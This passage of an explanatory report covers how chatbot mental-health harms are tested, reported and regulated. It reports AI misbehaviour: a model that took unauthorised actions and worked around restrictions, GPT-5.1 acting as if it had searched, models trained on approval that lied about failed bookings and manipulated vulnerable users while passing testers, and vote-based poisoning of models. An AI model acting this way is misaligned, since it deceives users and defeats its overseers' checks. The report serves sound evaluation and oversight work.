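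Policies that are too broad do damage. A chatbot told never to affirm an ungrounded belief might argue with users about their religion. OpenAI's wording avoids this by mentioning distress, but someone then has to judge distress from text. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, that is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.42 to 0.54.

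### A new evaluation

In the same October account, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It had acknowledged the gap on emotional reliance about five months earlier.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and reported these results.

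| | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm or suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable replies in an automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

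The prevalence figures are rough, and some users appear in more than one column. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The three measures of improvement also differ a great deal. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians saw a drop of 39%. Part of the gap may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The test cases were also designed to be unusually hard. But OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high automated score partly measures how well the model learned the company's definitions. The clinicians' ratings are probably a better measure of whether a reply was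 good, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose what to publish.

A new evaluation can give developers false confidence. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Of those, 26.8% were about postpartum depression and 0.9%, or about three conversations, were about psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations with little effect on its overall score.

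### OpenAI's results in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a broader test, MentalHealthBench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies, so developers knew too little about ordinary conversations on stress or a difficult relationship. The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% of them involve no acute problem. Two specialists independently wrote marking criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and 10 points, so one dangerous sentence can cancel out the points earned by several kind ones.

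Models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was. Both skills matter for the man who stopped taking his tablets. A good reply to him would probably begin by asking which tablets they were and whether his doctor knew. Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the answers, and published the scores.

According to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At that rate, a conversation with 100 replies would contain about one failure on average.

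### Independent tests

The non-profit Transluce published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of AI models, and automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to other people for support.

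Transluce identified half of the 14 behaviours during the evaluation. One of these, which recent models still do, is helping with creative writing when details suggest the story is about the user's own suicide. A developer who tested only for encouragement of suicide would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access but did not grade the results. OpenAI and Anthropic also provided anonymised information about real mental-health chats. Transluce has published the transcripts, the scores and a template of its legal agreements with the three companies, so outsiders can check its work.

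Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, ran a smaller test but used human raters. A researcher played "Lee", an isolated and depressed man, in a conversation with GPT-5 Instant in September 2025. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that the world was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models the whole conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a new message from Lee. Raters who didn't know which model had written the replies scored them for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

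GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without the earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it. Averaged over the three conversation lengths, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26, and their safety scores improved as the conversation grew longer. Gemini 3 Pro (1.60) and Grok 4.1 Fast (1.91), both released in November 2025, did about as badly as GPT-4o.

One of the messages was about stopping psychiatric medication. Given the full conversation, GPT-4o advised Lee to consult his prescriber. But it also accepted his claim that the drug dulled his view of the simulation, and suggested he log what he perceived without it. An evaluation that checked only for a referral to a doctor would have passed this reply.

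The researchers used a single role-played conversation and collected one reply for each combination of model, message and length, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss for that reason, so OpenAI's improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is probably real, although the study can't show which of the company's changes produced it.

Other tests are less encouraging. In *DelusionEval*, which uses conversations from people who reported harm, Moore and colleagues found that larger or newer models were not consistently better. The company Mpathic tested six major models with criteria from clinicians. The models mostly handled direct questions about suicide safely but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long chat, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). In October 2026,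 Common Sense Media found that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Together with Transluce's results, these findings suggest that developers have most improved how models handle the crises that are easiest to recognise.

### Turning real conversations into tests

*Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes a way to build tests from real conversations. The company takes ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, discards the last reply and has a new model write a replacement. Software then checks the replacement for unwanted behaviour. The new model is less likely to recognise this as a test because the earlier messages came from a real user.

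The work drew attention to GPT-5.1 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a fault that would have been hard to think of in advance. The method is limited for harms that develop slowly, because the user in the old conversation can't respond to the new reply. The test therefore covers only one step of a conversation, not the weeks that might follow.

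Developers can also turn known failures into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unauthorised actions and worked around restrictions. Existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access and built new ones from the incidents. When the model improved on the new evaluations, it also behaved more safely in real use. This is good evidence that they measured something relevant, though the company gives no figures.

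OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the original situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Good replay results can still be due to chance. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

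These incidents came from a company monitoring its own staff, not from public complaints. But a provider could treat a user's report the same way if it had kept the conversation, the model version and the settings.

### New labels for classifiers

Classifiers can act during a conversation by blocking a reply, showing a helpline or passing the chat to another model. To add a category of harm, a provider needs labelled examples, and there are very few for a rare harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early solution, which works as a loop.

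1. Take a large random sample of real traffic and have the current classifier score it.
2. Choose some examples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label them.
4. Retrain the classifier on the labels, then repeat with new traffic.

Suppose one message in 10,000 contains the harm. Labelling 1,000 random messages would have about a 10% chance of finding even one. If one in ten of the messages that the classifier scores highly contains the harm, labelling 1,000 of those would find about 100. Labelling messages the classifier is unsure about helps it learn the boundary between harmful and harmless, and labelling random messages may reveal harmful ones that it scores as harmless.

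The loop works much less well for a harm the classifier has never seen, because the classifier will give high scores to other kinds of content. Markov and colleagues used synthetic examples when they had too little real data, and user reports could serve the same purpose for a new category. Thirty confirmed complaints about praise for dangerous decisions would be a small training set, but they would be useful for starting a search for similar outputs.

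Adding a label to a classifier might take a few weeks. The main danger is that the classifier will interrupt harmless conversations. If it was trained on complaints about medication, it might react to the word "tablets" instead of the praise, and show a crisis message to people asking when to take their antibiotics. Some false alarms are unavoidable for any rare harm, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

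### Training on approval

Retraining can change how a model responds to situations that no rule or classifier anticipated, but it takes the longest and can alter behaviour unrelated to the complaint. Using feedback indirectly is safer than rewarding the model whenever users press thumbs up, though it takes much more work. A reviewer confirms the problem, an expert writes a better reply, and the developer trains the model on that reply.

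In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like chats and travel booking. The models learned to say a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage harmful behaviour, including drug use by a user recovering from addiction.

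In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulated them. It behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so a tester posing as an ordinary user would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another model to remove bad examples from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than people, and the experiments don't measure how often a commercial chatbot would learn to manipulate its users. But they show that a model can learn to do so from approval alone, without anyone intending it.

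Users can also abuse feedback channels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could influence what a model later told everyone, if the developer trained on those votes. They used this method to insert invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits into models. Dishonest votes in training data can change a model before anyone reads them, a more serious problem than the time reviewers lose to dishonest reports. A provider can reduce the risk by limiting how much one account contributes and by checking examples before training, but both measures slow down a method valued mainly for its speed.

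### Why one set of ratings can't do both jobs

Some providers may want to train on ratings and also watch them for signs of trouble. An invented example shows why this fails. Suppose users dislike 20% of careful replies to risky decisions, because nobody enjoys being questioned, but only 5% of flattering ones. At first, the model flatters in 10% of these conversations. Users dislike

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%

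of its replies. The developer then trains the model to avoid thumbs down, and it learns to flatter in 90% of them. Now users dislike

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

The harmful behaviour has become nine times as common, while dislikes have fallen by almost two-thirds. Anyone watching the ratings would conclude the update was a success. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train an update and then relied on ratings to help judge it.

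More ratings would make both percentages more precise but not more informative. The provider needs a second measure that the training never rewards, such as written complaints, a question sent to users a week later, or experts' opinions of a random sample. This measure can also become unreliable. If staff keep adjusting the model until complaints stop, they may end up choosing the version whose problems users are least likely to notice. Outside tests help, particularly if the developer doesn't see the cases in advance.

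### Checking that a fix worked

A model trained on a complaint will usually handle that complaint well, so the developer should test it on new cases. The developer could set aside half of the confirmed reports for testing before starting work on a fix, and ask people who haven't seen the other half to write more test cases. For the medication complaint, the tests should include other reckless decisions, and long conversations as well as single messages. They should also include people who deserve encouragement, such as someone who has gone back to their treatment, to check that the model hasn't stopped giving praise altogether.

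OpenAI similarly checked its safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. It reports that in everyday chats, replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference between them.

Tests should use the product that people use. Developers and researchers usually test through an API, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that they almost never test through the chat interface. Transluce compared the two and found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the API, except that they showed banners with sources of help.

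Next, reviewers should read random samples of conversations from before and after the fix, without knowing which is which. The samples must be large enough to distinguish the fix's effect from chance. If a harm occurs in 0.32% of conversations and the fix prevents 65% of cases, samples of 1,000 would contain about three cases before and one after, a difference that could easily be chance. Samples of 20,000 would contain about 64 and 22.

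Finally, the provider can check whether users report the harm less often, but it has to adjust for usage. Suppose complaints about dangerous advice on medication rose from 90 in the month before the fix to 100 in a month after it, while conversations about medication rose from 3 million to 5 million. The rate of complaints would have fallen by a third, from 30 per million conversations to 20. With so few complaints, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 50%.

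Even the adjusted rate can fall simply because people report less. The provider can check for this by looking at complaints about something the fix didn't touch, such as wrong dates in history answers. If those also fell by a third, the provider has probably changed how often people complain rather than how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

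## Where else can people report, and what does the law require?

So far the developer has received the complaints, investigated them and decided what to change. It is well placed to do so because it can read the transcripts, knows when it updated the model and can withdraw a bad update within a day or so. But it can define the problem too narrowly or ignore what the complaints show, and outsiders may never find out. Allan Brooks described his delusions to OpenAI in detail and got generic replies. Someone in his position might prefer to report to an independent body.

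### Who could run a reporting system

Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by an AI system report their experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves. The administrator also acts when the reports show certain patterns. For example, evidence of widespread, dangerous flattery by ChatGPT might lead to a rollback and an inquiry into why internal tests missed it.

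Relatives could report too. In one of the paper's sample reports, the model has been calling someone's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks.

The developer or an organisation that uses the product could run a reporting system. The hospital system whose doctors commented on an AI scribe couldn't rewrite the software, but it could advise doctors on when to use it and report the errors to the supplier. A government agency or a charity could also run one, but it would know little beyond what people sent in, and its main power would be legal action or bad publicity.

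Outside organisations have had mixed success with similar projects. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation asked people to install RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. A disproportionate share of these videos came from YouTube's recommendations, and people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

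Dai and colleagues also warn that such projects often depend on grants and close when the money runs out. UberCheats, another browser extension that won praise, no longer exists.

Drivers don't need a company's help to show what they earned. Chatbot users can supply their transcripts, as the participants in the Stanford study did, but not the system prompt or the version of the model that answered. An outside body could therefore establish that people were getting dangerous replies, but it would probably need the developer's help to find the cause.

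### Vaccines and bank complaints

Two American systems show that the usefulness of reports depends heavily on what the administrator does with them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, collects reports of illness after vaccination. Its analysts look for side effects reported unusually often for a particular vaccine, which can lead to further investigation.

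The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also takes complaints from the public about banks and other financial companies. It passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics who analysed the complaints in aggregate found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from insights in the complaint database. They conclude that the bureau chose to concentrate on individual cases, although the data would have supported broader work.

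The contrast is useful but somewhat oversimplified. An agency can use complaints to decide whom to investigate without announcing it, so the bureau's database may have had more influence than outsiders can see. VAERS analysts also have an easier job, since doctors have names for most illnesses and health agencies know roughly how many doses people received. And the first warning about myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination came from doctors who noticed cases among their own patients, not from VAERS.

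The bureau's approach also helps the person complaining. Under the CFPB's rules, Brooks would have had a right to a response from the company, while VAERS would only have added his case to a count. A good system for AI would count cases and also require companies to respond to the people who report them.

### Flaw disclosure and incident databases

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a disclosure system in which people who find flaws in AI systems report them in a standard format. Computer security has a similar tradition. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's address, the developer can act on a single report that includes the prompt.

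One report is much less informative when the fault is a tendency. If a chatbot praises one bad decision, that may just be an unlucky answer, and only many reports can suggest that it flatters people in general. Dai and colleagues say their proposal should borrow much from flaw disclosure, but that disclosure alone doesn't combine reports or specify which patterns would lead to action. The same is true of most bug bounties, which pay people for each fault they find.

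Incident databases collect many cases, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news headlines. Entries typically describe events, which can involve any kind of AI system. In one, police in New Orleans used facial recognition that the city had banned, a problem with police conduct rather than the software.

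Analysts can count such entries by type and severity, but can't use them to tell whether this month's version of a chatbot is worse than last month's. But these databases also cover many people who were harmed by someone else's use of AI and never saw a report button.

### Complaints about ChatGPT to the FTC

Americans can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC generally doesn't settle individual disputes, but it uses complaints to look for patterns and decide what to investigate.

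In 2025 the magazine WIRED used a public records request to obtain about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, made between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but a few described delusions. In March 2025 a mother in Utah complained that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

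She contacted the FTC about six weeks before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Her account is unverified, and she wasn't in the conversation. But it includes the advice about medication and the effect on the family, the two details a developer would most want.

Two hundred complaints in over two and a half years is a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so they don't measure how common such harms are. They are better evidence that a channel outside the company can receive an early warning. But a warning sent there doesn't necessarily reach anyone who can change the model, and the public learned of these complaints only because a journalist asked for them.

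### What the rules require

Six sets of rules are relevant to reports about AI outputs. They differ in whether they require anyone to collect reports, analyse them or publish the results.

| Rule | In force | Collect reports? | Analyse them? | Publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, monitoring and serious incidents | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | Providers must collect data on performance, but the rule doesn't specify a channel for users | Yes, and they must investigate serious incidents | No |
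| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | A reporting channel is one suggested safeguard | Providers need reasonable measures to correct reported misuse | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025 | User feedback is one example of a monitoring method | Yes, for large-scale risks | No duty to publish feedback |
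| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The state must accept reports from the public | The state reviews them | An annual report from January 2027 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Yes | Providers must handle each complaint, but needn't look for patterns | Only the procedure and time limits |
| Google Play's policy | Early 2024 | Yes | Recommended | No |

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets into a university. Chatbots for general conversation mostly fall outside this group. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as revised in July 2026. Under that text, providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a system performs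 throughout its life. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, which could include complaints.

Providers must also tell the authorities about serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before making any change to the system during the investigation that might hide the cause, so a company planning a quick rollback should keep a copy of the old version.

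This definition suits new harms better than most report menus do, because it starts from what happened to the person. If someone died after weeks of flattering replies from a high-risk system, the provider would have to report the death even if its taxonomy had no entry for flattery. But someone has to suspect the connection first, since the duty applies only if there is at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident.

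Sources disagree on when incident reporting starts. The articles on monitoring and incidents formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the revision postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says reporting starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists August 2026 for many of the regulated products. The later dates seem more likely, because a provider can hardly report on a high-risk system before the definition applies. Most systems already on sale by then will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly.

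People can also complain to the authorities that a provider has broken the Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can investigate after a complaint and must publish any finding that a company broke the rules. But a harm that nobody has listed is often not a breach of any rule.

The revision also bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to systems that could foreseeably be used this way and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the safeguards should correct "observed or reported misuse", and it mentions reporting methods as one option for providers that keep control of their system. A provider that ignores a report may therefore find it harder to argue that its safeguards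 were adequate.

The safety chapter of the **EU code of practice** applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". It lists end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of ways to monitor a model after release. Signatories also promise to track, document and report serious incidents, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider could probably follow the code without reading every complaint, as long as it monitored large-scale risks in other ways.

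**California.** SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Few chatbot complaints would qualify, and a mother worried about her son's medication, for example, would have to report it elsewhere. This is because the law is mainly about catastrophic risks, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

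Starting on 1 January 2027, the state must also report to its legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain the individual reports through records requests, and that even legislators and the governor may receive versions without details that companies call trade secrets. A journalist therefore couldn't use a records request in California as WIRED did with the FTC.

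**China.** The interim measures require providers of generative AI services to set up a convenient way for the public to complain. Providers must publish the procedure and time limits, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. Of the six sets of rules, this one most clearly requires a reply. But a provider could answer each complaint without noticing that hundreds of them described the same problem.

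**Google Play.** An app store can impose a duty on developers everywhere, and much sooner than a legislature can. Google announced its rule in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Google's *AI-Generated Content* says that apps "must" let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and that developers "should" use the reports to improve filtering and moderation. A developer that offered in-app reporting but ignored the reports would still meet the mandatory requirement.

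The word "offensive" also suggests insults and obscene pictures more than a warm reply that praises someone for stopping treatment. Google counts content that encourages self-harm or dangerous activities as a violation, but a user who sees only the button may not know that. The policy exempts apps that only summarise documents, so an app that omits the notice period from a lease summary wouldn't need a report button.

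### How much to publish

None of these rules requires a provider to publish what its users complain about. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies should publish figures regularly, as social media companies do. For each category of harmful output, a company would report how it defines and detects the harm, how often people encountered it, and how well its safeguards work.

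Figures by category would help outsiders check known harms, but they could hide new ones, just as a preset menu does. A company could also publish the number of complaints that fit no category, with paraphrased examples. Academics found trends in the complaints about banks because they could study the complaints themselves.

Privacy is the best reason for withholding some of this. Family or an employer may still recognize the person behind a complaint about three weeks of delusions, even with the name removed. A rule against publishing small groups, like Clio's, would protect that person but would also hide the first few cases of a new harm. It would be safer to ask people, when they report, whether the provider may publish a paraphrase, and to let approved researchers read the originals under a duty of confidentiality.

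Publication can also help people who want to misuse a system. If a report includes a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the developer should fix the fault before anyone publishes the prompt. There is little reason to delay publishing a report that a chatbot flatters its users, because the description gives an attacker nothing useful. A public running total of reports may encourage people who noticed the same problem to come forward, but it also shows an organised group how well its campaign of false reports is working.

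Companies also have reasons to resist, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention damage to reputation, legal risk and the fear of helping competitors. A dated complaint creates legal risk because it can show that a company knew about a danger before someone was hurt. A company worried about this might publish less or make its report form harder to find. California keeps incident reports secret, which should make developers more willing to report frankly, but the public can't check whether the state or the company responded well.

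Narayanan and Kapoor reply that staying silent will harm a company's reputation once people recognise the benefits of openness. That seems optimistic while publication is voluntary. If one company reports 40,000 complaints about dangerous advice and its rivals report nothing, that company will look more dangerous, even if the only real difference is that it has a better report button. A legal duty on all large providers to report complaints would remove much of this disadvantage, especially if they also had to publish how many conversations they handled and how people could complain.
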